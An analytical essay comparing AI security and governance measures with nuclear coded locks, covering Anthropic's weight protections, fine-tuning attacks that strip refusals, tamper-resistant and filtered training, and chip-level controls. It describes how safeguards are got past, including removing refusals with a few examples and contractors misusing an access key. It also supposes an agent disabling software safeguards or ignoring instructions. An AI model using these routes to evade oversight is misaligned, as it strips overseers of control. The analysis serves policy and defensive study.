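The 2025 document describes the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections that Anthropic introduced that May with Claude Opus 4. They are for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security part includes more than 100 new controls, and 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees were then working on security or related tasks.

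An employee who needs access to the weights has to identify himself with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This resembles the nuclear two-person rule, but the second person has a weaker role. A missile officer's partner has to turn a key at the moment of launch, while a colleague who approves an access request may not see what the employee does with the access.

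Limiting the speed of outgoing data partly closes that gap, because the weights of a large model take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes at ten gigabits a second. At ten megabits a second, it takes more than 18 days, which gives security staff a chance to notice the traffic and block it.

Anthropic called its first version of this control preliminary. It hoped eventually to set the limit so low that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to get the weights out undetected. Like a padlock on a bunker, the control delays a thief so that guards have time to respond. With weights, they have to respond before the copying ends, because nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen file, whereas guards can recapture a stolen warhead. Copying also leaves the original in place, so nothing is visibly missing.

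The controls also need protection from tampering. Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on each change to its security code and extra reviews for some changes. It uses Claude to help with routine reviews, mostly of less sensitive files. In 2025 it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls. Exceptions are hard to avoid entirely, because a company that forbade all large transfers could not deliver a new model to its cloud partners.

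These measures make theft harder for an employee acting alone, but Anthropic does not claim that they would stop every such employee. It promises protection against "basic" insiders, whom it defines as people without standing or temporary access to the systems that process weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and falls outside the standard. The two-person approval applies to exactly these people, but Anthropic does not promise that it will stop them.

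Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's version history (2026). The company called its widening of the exclusion minor. The new wording is at least an honest account of what the controls can do, but the change came in the month the protections took effect, and it excluded the employees best placed to take the weights.

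### What the leadership could lift

A chief executive who wanted a copy of the weights might need an engineer to make it and a second employee to approve it, but both would work for him. The controls could slow him down only if one of these employees refused or reported him.

The leadership also largely sets the rules about the controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of the policy behind the ASL-3 standard, is voluntary by its own description. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. Under the 2025 document, the company may turn the protections off if it decides that a model does not need them.

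Under the custodian test, approval by two people is at least partly self-enforcing against one engineer but compliance-dependent for the company as a whole. The policy makes it harder for the leadership to change the protections quietly, though nothing in it blocks such a change. Anthropic promises to keep its present protections or replace them with equally strong ones, and to report noteworthy changes. At least 200 employees see its unredacted risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously.

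The policy also recommends stronger controls once AI can automate the work of top research teams. These are meant to stop every employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the company's internal rules on using its models. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument against one developer stopping research alone, but it is less convincing as an argument against restraining the chief executive, which would probably set the developer back far less.

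Such a control would need a code holder whom the chief executive could not dismiss. The trust or a government might hold the code, but either could then interfere with the company's operations, much as a supplier that held a key could have interfered with the Pentagon's.

### How strong an attacker the controls can stop

The RAND Corporation, where researchers had proposed a coded lock for nuclear weapons in 1958, returned to a similar problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. The report sorts security into five levels by the attacker that each should withstand:

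1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals making opportunistic attempts.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Standard operations by the most capable state agencies.
5. Those agencies' highest-priority operations.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are roughly at the third level, with a large exception for insiders who can get access. They also don't cover states that target the company specifically. In 2025 the company expected testing to confirm that its models would not add much to such a state's ability to do harm. This was reasonable for weapons knowledge, because a government with its own weapons scientists has little use for a model that helps beginners. The same reasoning is much less reassuring for a model that is good at hacking or AI research, which any government might want.

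The 2026 policy accordingly recommends security roughly at RAND's fourth level for models that can replace scarce weapons experts or automate research. By rud.is' account, Anthropic wrote in an August report that no leading AI developer, including itself, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers using new methods. The public version of that report lists ten controls on the weights but redacts caveats on six, without identifying which six. Like the Department of Energy's secrecy about nuclear locks, the redactions keep useful information from thieves but also prevent outsiders from judging how hard the controls are to defeat.

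Anthropic has started preparing for stronger attackers. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, according to its roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). It had given less attention to physical security that would match these networks. Anthropic also says in the roadmap that AI could plausibly automate top-level research "as soon as early 2027", but its target date for a broad programme of security improvements is 1 July 2027. If both dates hold, the models will be worth a state's best effort to steal before the company has finished the improvements.

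### Access without the weights

People can also misuse a guarded model without obtaining its weights. Contractors at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview. The route to that model stayed open for about two weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic closed it within 90 minutes of learning about it. This ended the access because nobody had taken the weights; contractors with their own copy could have kept using the model.

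Keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee that the safeguards around them are on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic didn't apply the classifiers that block help with biological weapons to any traffic from outside contractors who rate its models' answers. The traffic included about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to rud.is. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. A later review found no evidence of concerning misuse. Like the Minuteman lock set to zeros, the safeguard was installed but didn't restrain the people it was meant for, although here the cause was a mistake.

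People can also copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means collecting its answers through ordinary use and training another model on them. Anthropic treats an attempt as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the other model at coding, hacking or biology. The company disguises some of the intermediate text that makes this training effective, but describes the defence as "not yet highly robust". Better defences against distillation would make stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

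### Published weights and their licences

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, two-person approval and limits on outgoing data no longer protect them. Everyone who downloads the file becomes a custodian, and the remaining restrictions are the licence and any safeguards trained into the model.

A licence may forbid some uses, such as weapons development or fraud. Like Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, it is compliance-dependent, but it is usually weaker. Anthropic knew who its customer was and could withhold the next model. The publisher of an open-weight model may not know who has downloaded it, and can't withhold the next version from one user while publishing it to everybody else. Licences probably do influence large companies, which have lawyers and something to lose in court, but they have much less effect on someone planning a crime.

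There are also very many custodians. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than two million by 2025, many of them altered versions of other people's models. Compressed models run on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor them. European law imposes duties on people who significantly modify a model, but Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to meet the threshold for significant modification.

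### Why a learned refusal is easy to remove

A model learns chemistry from the text used in its first and longest stage of training. Later, the developer trains it to refuse certain requests. This makes the model more likely to refuse a dangerous question than to answer it, but removes little of its knowledge of chemistry. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to make it more likely to answer.

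Gomes cites an experiment by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues in which retraining a model on ten examples, for less than 20 cents, compromised its safety training. He also cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards within minutes. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model to pass the safety tests required by the company's own standard if the model's weights were public, or if untrusted users could retrain it without supervision.

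A trained refusal still stops people who only type questions into the model and give up when it declines, but it hardly delays someone willing to retrain the model. Once one person publishes a retrained version, everyone else can get past the refusal by downloading it.

Gomes argues that restricting publication is the wrong remedy, because Qi's experiment also worked on a closed model whose developer, OpenAI, sold retraining as a service. He is right that keeping the weights private does not solve the problem if the company retrains the model for anyone who pays. But a company that sells retraining can inspect the examples, test the result and close the account, and it loses these controls if it publishes the weights. His other arguments for openness are stronger. Most countries lack the computing power to train leading models, and published weights are one of the few ways they can run and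 adapt AI without depending on a foreign supplier. He also worries that tighter restrictions would push users towards unsupervised channels.

### Attempts to make the safeguards last

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make a safeguard survive retraining. While the developer is still training the model, their method repeatedly makes a temporary copy, retrains it towards the forbidden ability as an attacker would, and then adjusts the original so that the same retraining will make less progress next time.

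In symbols, let *θ* stand for the model's weights and *A(θ)* for the weights after a simulated attack *A*. The method looks for a *θ* that makes this sum small:

*ordinary error(θ) + λ × average harmful ability(A(θ))*

The first term keeps the model useful. The second is low only if the model remains harmless, on average, after several kinds of attack. The number *λ* sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance, and the paper found a trade-off between the two.

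Tamirisa and colleagues measured resistance in training steps. Each step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has seen a small batch of examples. They reported that their safeguards held for hundreds of steps, and for thousands against some attacks. Ordinary refusals usually fail after far fewer steps.

Qi led a second study that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which examined this method and another. Safeguards that had seemed durable could fail when the testers made small changes to how they ran an attack, in some cases just by repeating it with different random choices. The study concluded that such defences are very hard to evaluate and that researchers should claim resistance only to the kinds of attack they have tested thoroughly.

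That finding is especially serious for published weights, because anyone can copy them. If each attempt to remove a safeguard has a 5 percent chance of working, someone who makes 50 independent attempts, each on a fresh copy, has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A nuclear lock can limit the number of attempts by disabling the weapon after too many wrong codes, but someone attacking published weights loses some computing time with each failure and can start again from the original file.

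For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data before training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by earlier methods that developers apply after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

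Three hundred million tokens is about as much text as 2,000 long books. Collecting that much specialized text is an obstacle for an amateur, though much less of one for a state laboratory. The computing is a smaller obstacle, because the models had originally trained on about 550 billion tokens, more than 1,800 times as many.

| Safeguard in the published file | Resistance reported | Main limits |
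|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | As few as ten examples, for under 20 cents | The knowledge stays in the weights |
| Tamper-resistant training (Tamirisa and colleagues) | Hundreds of steps, and thousands against some attacks | Costs some ordinary ability, and can fail when the attack changes slightly |
| Filtered training data (O'Brien and colleagues) | Up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | The model can use dangerous material that someone supplies |

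The figures come from different models and attacks, so they give an order of magnitude at best. The number of steps alone is also a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because a model learns more from a step with better examples.

The last limit in the table is serious. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use the missing information if it appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool, so they recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. Gomes similarly concluded in 2026 that, for published models generally, no single kind of protection covers every threat. He would add controls in the chips that run them.

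### Locked and absent capabilities

A capability is locked if the weights contain what the model needs for a task but something blocks its use. It is absent if the model never learned what it needs or no longer has it. A user who gets no useful answer may be unable to tell whether the capability is locked or absent.

Retraining can help show whether a capability is locked or absent. If a model starts answering expert questions about many dangerous organisms after ten short examples, it can't have learned the subject from those examples, so the capability was locked. If it improves only as fast as a comparable model being trained on the subject for the first time, the capability was probably absent. The test is imperfect because a stronger lock may need a different attack, as Qi's second study found.

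An attacker's cost depends on whether a capability is locked or absent. If removing the block costs *B* and teaching the model the capability from the beginning costs *C*, an attacker who wants a locked capability pays whichever is lower. For an ordinary refusal, *B* may be a few cents, even if the developer spent millions of dollars training the knowledge behind it. If the capability is absent, there is no block to remove, and the attacker has to pay *C*. Once *B* exceeds *C*, strengthening the lock further adds no protection, because the attacker will teach the model the capability instead.

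Ukraine had a similar choice between unlocking the warheads it inherited and building new ones. For an AI model, *C* also falls over time as computing gets cheaper and useful text becomes easier to find. An attacker may avoid both costs by using another published model without the lock or the gap.

Leaving knowledge out of a model also hinders legitimate users. Anthropic can exempt a vetted laboratory from some of its classifiers because the model behind them still has the knowledge. An exemption can't restore knowledge the model lacks, so a vaccine researcher who needs it has to retrain the model, supply the missing documents or use a different model. Omitting the knowledge therefore gives up the "always" half of the nuclear always/never requirement to serve the "never" half.

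Filtering out a skill is also harder than filtering out a set of facts. A developer can remove papers about a particular virus and still have a good general assistant. But hacking draws on the same programming knowledge as repairing software, so a filter thorough enough to remove the first ability would damage the second. A model that reasons well may also infer some of the removed facts from the ordinary biology or chemistry that remains. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, so their resistance doesn't show how much a far more capable model could reconstruct.

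## AI chips that would check location, licence or workload

Gomes's suggestion to put controls in the hardware is attractive mainly because anyone can copy a file of model weights, but the chips that run it come from a few factories. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules for those chips could therefore leave almost all other computing unaffected.

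The United States already restricts where companies may sell AI chips, but an export rule has much less effect after the sale. A dealer in a permitted country can ship the chips to a forbidden one, where they work just as well. By the custodian test, the chip's owner is the custodian and the restriction depends on his compliance. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a check or restriction built into the chips or the equipment around them. Some versions would prevent the chip itself from working unless it passed a check, which is the closest thing in AI to a coded lock on a weapon.

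### Five proposals and how close they are

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts twenty mechanisms by how close they are to working. A "currently deployable" mechanism exists as a product or working prototype. Engineers could build a "near-term" one without new research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is an idea with no clear way to build it. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

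Most of the measures Ansari rates as currently deployable are administrative, such as export controls, data centre inspections, and cloud companies' power to close a customer's account. The proposals that resemble a lock all rank lower. The ratings in this table are Ansari's, except for throttling, which a Princeton team proposed three months later.

| Proposal | What it checks | If the check fails | Who would hold the keys | Readiness |
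|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location report | How quickly the chip answers trusted servers | Somebody gets an alert, or the chip stops | A regulator or chipmaker | Near-term in software, requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Renewable licence | Whether the chip has a valid licence | The chip stops or slows drastically | A regulator or a group of governments | Requires R&D |
| Cluster limit | Which other chips are connected, or how many | The chip refuses or restricts the connection | Whoever may change the limit | Speculative if built into chips |
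| Throttling | Nothing by itself, since it acts on a signal | AI work slows by up to 80 percent | Undecided | Simulated only |
| Sealed processor (flexHEG) | Whatever the agreed rules require | The chip refuses the work | Anyone from the owner to a group of states | Requires R&D |

A chip can show roughly where it is because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with its own secret key, and the server times the exchange. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres from the server, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts it within 1,500 kilometres. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is but not nearer, so the method works well for confirming that a chip is where it should be, but much less well for finding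 one that has stopped answering.

Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. But a location report doesn't restrict anything by itself, because a smuggler's chips would still work after reporting that they are in the wrong country. The restriction would enforce itself only if chips shut down when they can't confirm their location, which Brass and Aarne call region locking.

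A renewable licence would block the chip more directly. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version they call offline licensing, in which a regulator issues a cryptographic key that expires after the chip has done a set amount of work, and the owner then needs a new key. Under one design from RAND, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1 percent of its normal performance, so a smuggler would need a hundred chips to do the work of one licensed chip. Intel already sells a product that unlocks paid features on its processors in a similar way, though it wasn't designed to withstand a hostile government.

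Another design would spread thousands of small off switches across the chip, each needing regular renewal. Each switch takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 would take 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of recent years. Ansari thinks this transistor budget looks tight once designers add protection against tampering.

A nuclear weapon with a permissive action link can sit locked for thirty years and needs its code only once. Both chip designs would instead require a new licence every few weeks or months throughout the chip's working life, and the issuer could refuse each renewal.

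Training a leading model needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so cluster limits restrict how chips communicate. In the "fixed set" version, a chip communicates at full speed only with a group of partners chosen in advance. In the "adjustable cap" version, chips check one another's identities and accept connections only up to a limit that a trusted authority can raise or lower. One American proposal would have limited traffic outside the group to 1 gigabyte a second, compared with the 900 that a fast link between chips can carry.

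But developers are learning to train models with far less communication between machines. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that one project synchronized its machines only once every 38 minutes. These models were well behind the leading ones, but if the method keeps improving, a cluster limit will slow a large training run without preventing it. The limit would also be a nuisance for honest owners, who constantly replace broken chips and would need permission to add each new one to the group.

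### Slowing a model down

The Princeton proposal is meant for a different custodian, an AI agent that has broad access to the computer it runs on and may be able to switch off any safeguard written in software. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose a control that the agent can't reach. Shutting down the whole chip would also stop every other program on it, which is hard to justify if nobody is sure that the agent is doing anything wrong.

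Researchers simulated four ways of restricting a chip's use of its own fast memory. When a restriction left only an eighth of the normal resource available, AI work slowed by up to 80 percent, so an hour's work could take five hours. Most of the other programs tested, such as scientific calculations and graphics, slowed much less. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on a modern chip. The restrictions needed negligible extra circuitry.

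Slowing an agent would help a supervisor when the agent takes many steps in the time a person needs to read one report. The supervisor would have more time, and the job would not be left half finished. Slowing would be less effective against an owner with plenty of hardware, who could divide many kinds of work among five times as many chips.

Ma and Forzani call the control "non-bypassable", but this partly restates their assumption that neither the model nor a hostile person with the chip in hand can alter it. They also leave open how anyone would detect that a model is misbehaving and who would be entitled to give the order. The signal could come from a classifier on the chip, which would need advances in understanding what models do internally, or from a trusted outside authority, which would then hold the key.

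### A sealed processor that enforces agreed rules

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research funder ARIA, proposes sealing the AI chip in an enclosure with a second, smaller processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could check it against a set of rules and refuse work that breaks them.

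The enclosure would respond to tampering much as the active protection system on some American warheads does. An attempt to open it would erase the secret keys inside. The chip could then no longer sign statements about its own use, so nobody would trust its reports. A stricter version would also burn out tiny fuses to ruin the chip. Only that version would reliably deny the owner a working chip, but false alarms would presumably destroy some honest owners' expensive hardware.

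The rules could cover how much computing goes into a model, which safety tests a developer runs during training, or where the chip operates. They could also cover the model's weights. A developer could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved flexHEG devices, with its safeguards attached. Another country could then use the model privately on its own soil without being able to copy it or retrain it to remove the refusals. If this worked, foreign users would get much of what they want from published weights, and the developer would keep more control than publication allows.

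Checking a chip's workload is harder than checking its location or licence. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia added the counters to help programmers find faults, and software can access them. Ansari also reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but in tests on customers who weren't trying to hide anything. Even at that accuracy, a chip that blocked every job the classifier flagged would get about one job in twenty wrong, which would be intolerable for a cloud company and might be worse for a hospital.

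Nobody has built a flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they concede that early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules, and that their original vision, in which the device judged compliance entirely on its own, had feasibility problems. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining licences, computing limits and fixed groups of chips into a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that could stop dangerous training runs. They acknowledge that the mechanisms that require hardware changes aren't ready to deploy.

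### An owner with years to work on the lock

Someone who seizes a bomb on an airfield may have only minutes to get past its lock before soldiers arrive. The owner of an AI chip can work on it for years in his own building, with engineers on staff, and can buy more chips if he ruins a few while learning. His position is closer to Ukraine's than to that of someone seizing a bomb at the German airfield, except that he has no toxic fuel to handle.

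Existing security features aren't designed to stop this owner. Nvidia puts secret keys in the H100 at manufacture, and the chip can check that its internal software is genuine. These features are mainly meant to protect a cloud company's customers from each other and from outsiders. A RAND report quoted by Ansari found that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that runs most AI).

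Ansari therefore asks whom a lock has to stop. Ansari thinks current techniques could be good enough against companies that only want to avoid fees or paperwork, if chipmakers apply them properly. Well-funded criminals or other non-state groups could do more, and the smallest proposed security circuits may not have room for the defences needed against them. A state with specialized laboratories could probably defeat the protection on an individual chip, but doing this to thousands of chips, one by one, would be implausibly expensive even for a state. Ansari thinks the more serious danger is that a state might corrupt the design or the factory, so that every chip in a production run has the same hidden weakness.

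Suppose it costs *F* to find a way past the lock and *c* to apply it to each chip. Defeating the lock on *n* chips then costs *F* + *nc*. If *F* is $20 million, *c* is $5,000, and the owner needs 10,000 chips, the total is $70 million. If the weakness is in software and costs almost nothing to reuse, the owner pays about $20 million, and the next owner may pay nothing. These figures are invented, because nobody has built such a lock and no public estimate exists. Designers care more about keeping *c* high than about making a single chip impregnable, because one unlocked chip is almost useless for training a leading model. A warhead lock, by contrast, has to be nearly perfect, because one working weapon is enough for a catastrophe.

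For states, Ansari would accept tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find later. This is comparable to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a government has diverted nuclear material but can't physically prevent it. Tamper evidence makes sense for a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but it doesn't help with a chip smuggled into a country that refuses them, because no one will inspect the chip.

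O'Gara and colleagues set a higher standard, saying that protection may have to withstand state attackers, and they list resistance to physical tampering among the unsolved problems. Petrie and colleagues think a high standard of physical security could take several years to reach. On the public evidence, a well-made licence system would probably stop most companies and many smugglers. It would also delay a determined government, but nobody can yet estimate for how long.

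### China's questions about the H20

Even if a chip's lock were unbreakable, the chip's owner and the holder of the key would be different parties. China's reaction in 2025 showed how the government of an owner's country was likely to respond.

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip for Chinese customers, to comply with American export limits. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington let the company resume sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature.

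Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that chips should never have back doors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. He did not object to optional software that customers install and control themselves.

Reber's argument is strong against a secret control, or one that a single government can use at will, but much weaker against a location report that can't stop the chip. A Chinese buyer can't easily tell them apart, because nobody can inspect tens of billions of transistors and be sure that none of them responds to a signal from abroad. Petrie and colleagues recognize this problem and would publish the design of the guarantee processor and let every party monitor the processor's supply chain.

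China's concern would also apply if the H20 had no back door. American law could openly require a licence that Washington could refuse to renew. A Chinese data centre would then possess chips without controlling whether they ran, much as Ukraine possessed nuclear weapons without the codes to use them. A chipmaker that issued such licences could not tell anyone, as Anthropic could tell the Pentagon about its model, that it had no means of switching off what it had delivered.

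### The Chip Security Act

The leading American proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act, which the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to his press release *UNANIMOUS*. The week before, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which made the bill more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that a country exporting advanced chips needs "confidence that they don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*).

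Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, lists three ways to track a chip under the bill: inspections of the building, statements by the company, or signals that the chip answers. Two of the three don't need any new hardware. None would stop a smuggled chip from working, so the bill is less drastic than the Chinese regulator might fear. It would make smuggling easier to detect and therefore riskier, but the restriction would still depend on the owner's compliance.

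In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, doubted that even this was practical, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's technical staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. But Foster's account fits Ansari's near-term rating for software checks. It also fits Nvidia's announcement in December 2025 of Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. The association's doubts would be more convincing if they were about a tracking device that had to keep working for years in a smuggler's possession.

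The cost to the government would be small, at about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026).

Opponents worry more about lost exports, since foreign customers may prefer chips that don't send data to the US government. Three companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that reliable checks would instead speed up export approvals, open new markets and increase sales. They develop location technology and admitted that they would benefit, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report. O'Gara and colleagues, who don't sell location equipment, similarly argue that if officials could see where chips ended up, they would have less reason to ban sales to every country through which smugglers might route them. The checks would probably help sales in countries that Washington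 partly trusts and hurt them where the buyer's government already suspects a back door.

By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. Lawmakers had questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he knowingly helped advanced chips reach China, and the hearing increased support for tighter controls in both parties. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The next day, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House's final version included the Act and two other export control bills, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

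### Sharing the keys among states

If no country will accept restrictions that another country controls, several countries could control them jointly. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changing a flexHEG's rules might require the agreement of a quorum of states, and that certain actions, such as a very large training run, might need several governments' approval. Ansari compares this to the two-person rule, with governments in place of officers.

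The strongest argument for such chips is that, with them, rivals could make promises that they couldn't secretly break. The United States might agree to limit the size of its training runs if it knew that China's chips enforced the same limit, and China might agree for the same reason. Neither country can see inside the other's data centres or wants to let inspectors read its models. A chip that enforced the limit and reported only that its owner had stayed below it would give each country some assurance without revealing much. If the United States alone held the keys, it could exempt itself while the limit still bound everyone else.

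A shared key also makes sabotage harder, by an amount that depends on the voting rule. Suppose five states hold shares, and each is unavailable or unwilling one time in ten, independently of the others. A licence would be approved only 59 percent of the time if all five had to agree, but 99 percent of the time if any three were enough. Any member could also disable everyone else's chips under the unanimous rule by withholding approval. With a majority rule, three allies could control licensing together and leave the other two with no say.

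Whether chips run or stop by default matters just as much. They could run unless a majority votes to stop them, which protects owners from a blockade but lets a dangerous project continue while members negotiate. Or they could stop unless a majority renews their licences, which is safer against a dangerous project but much worse for everyone else if the members cannot agree. This is the always/never problem again, but here banks and power companies, as well as armies, would need the "always" half. Petrie and colleagues list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules, which would let ordinary uses continue whatever the members decided. That would remove much of the danger, provided the chip can tell an ordinary use from a forbidden one.

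Ansari rates shared control as speculative. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would choose the members, how they would protect their shares of the key, or what should happen when one of them doesn't respond. These questions are harder than the cryptography for requiring several signatures. The United States and the Soviet Union never gave each other a share in the codes for their nuclear weapons. In 1992, four post-Soviet presidents were supposed to decide jointly on the use of nuclear weapons and had a telephone line for doing so, but Moscow held the codes.

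### Sabotage, surveillance and the chips already sold

A key that could stop thousands of data centres would be a target for theft, whoever held it. To limit this risk, Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuit that destroys a tampered chip separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But they also suggest that the processor might block the chip unless it installs an update about every three months. Whoever controls the updates could then stop every chip within about three months by withholding them, and so could an attacker who prevented the issuer from releasing them.

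A longer interval would reduce this danger, but it would also let a smuggler use a stolen chip for longer. The same trade-off applies to ordinary licences. If they are renewed every year, owners have plenty of time to get through a dispute with the issuer, but a thief can also use a stolen chip at full performance for up to a year.

Checks on use also give governments a new way to watch people. O'Gara and colleagues warn of surveillance that could suppress legitimate activities, and note that companies would worry about trade secrets. A location report shows only where a chip is, but renewals of a licence that expires with use show how heavily the owner uses the chip, and a workload check may show what the owner uses it for. FlexHEGs could limit this by reporting only a conclusion, for instance that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train. Ansari still considers perfect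 privacy and perfect verification "fundamentally in tension", because an inspector who learns less has less evidence that the conclusion is true.

The chips already in use have no such locks. Ansari cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If they had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the controls would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and early 2034. Software location checks could come sooner, since some existing chips, including the H100, have the features these checks need.

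Older chips become less important as their share of the world's AI computing shrinks. If the total stock doubled every year, the chips in use today would make up a sixteenth of it after four years. But developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing, so a fixed stock of unlocked chips can produce better models each year.

The plan also assumes that a few companies in a few countries will still make nearly all the best chips when the locks are ready. China is spending heavily to end its dependence on those companies, and Ansari cites a study that found overly strict export controls can speed up a rival's own innovation. A lock that buyers regard as a foreign kill switch could have the same effect. It would restrict them only while locked chips were better than the unlocked ones they could get.

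## Whether AI restrictions can be built like nuclear locks

A chip that stops working without a licence resembles a nuclear weapon with a coded lock, known as a permissive action link. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) quotes Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, as saying that "we need to find effectively the permissive action link for AI". He meant a safety technology that a country would want its competitors to use as well.

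The table compares the main cases by the custodian test. "Nothing" under defeat cost means the custodian already had everything he needed to break the rule.

| Case | Custodian | Code holder | Defeat cost | Whose willingness remains necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs in Europe before the locks | Allied pilots and squadrons | None | Nothing | The pilots', their commanders' and the host government's |
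| Bombs in Europe with coded locks | The same units and their American guards | Commanders above them | Secret; low for the first locks, reportedly beyond a national laboratory for later ones | The code holders' |
| Minuteman before 1977 | Launch crews | Apparently the crews | Normally the agreement of four officers | The crews' |
| Minuteman since 1977 | Launch crews | Higher command posts | Secret | The command posts' |
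| British missile submarines | The crew | None ashore | The agreement of a few key officers | The crew's |
| US missile submarines since 1997 | The crew | Commanders ashore | Secret | The code holders' |
| Soviet missiles in Ukraine | Ukraine | Moscow | An estimated 6 to 18 months | Moscow's, and later Ukraine's |
| Contract limits on Claude Gov | The Pentagon and its contractors | None | Nothing | The Pentagon's |
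| Agent with instructions not to act | The agent | None | Nothing | The agent's |
| Agent without the necessary access | The agent | Whoever controls access | A software flaw or a human mistake | That of the people who control access |
| Guarded model weights | The developer and its cloud partners | The developer's leadership | For one employee, a colleague's approval; for the leadership, cooperative staff | The leadership's, and that of insiders with access |
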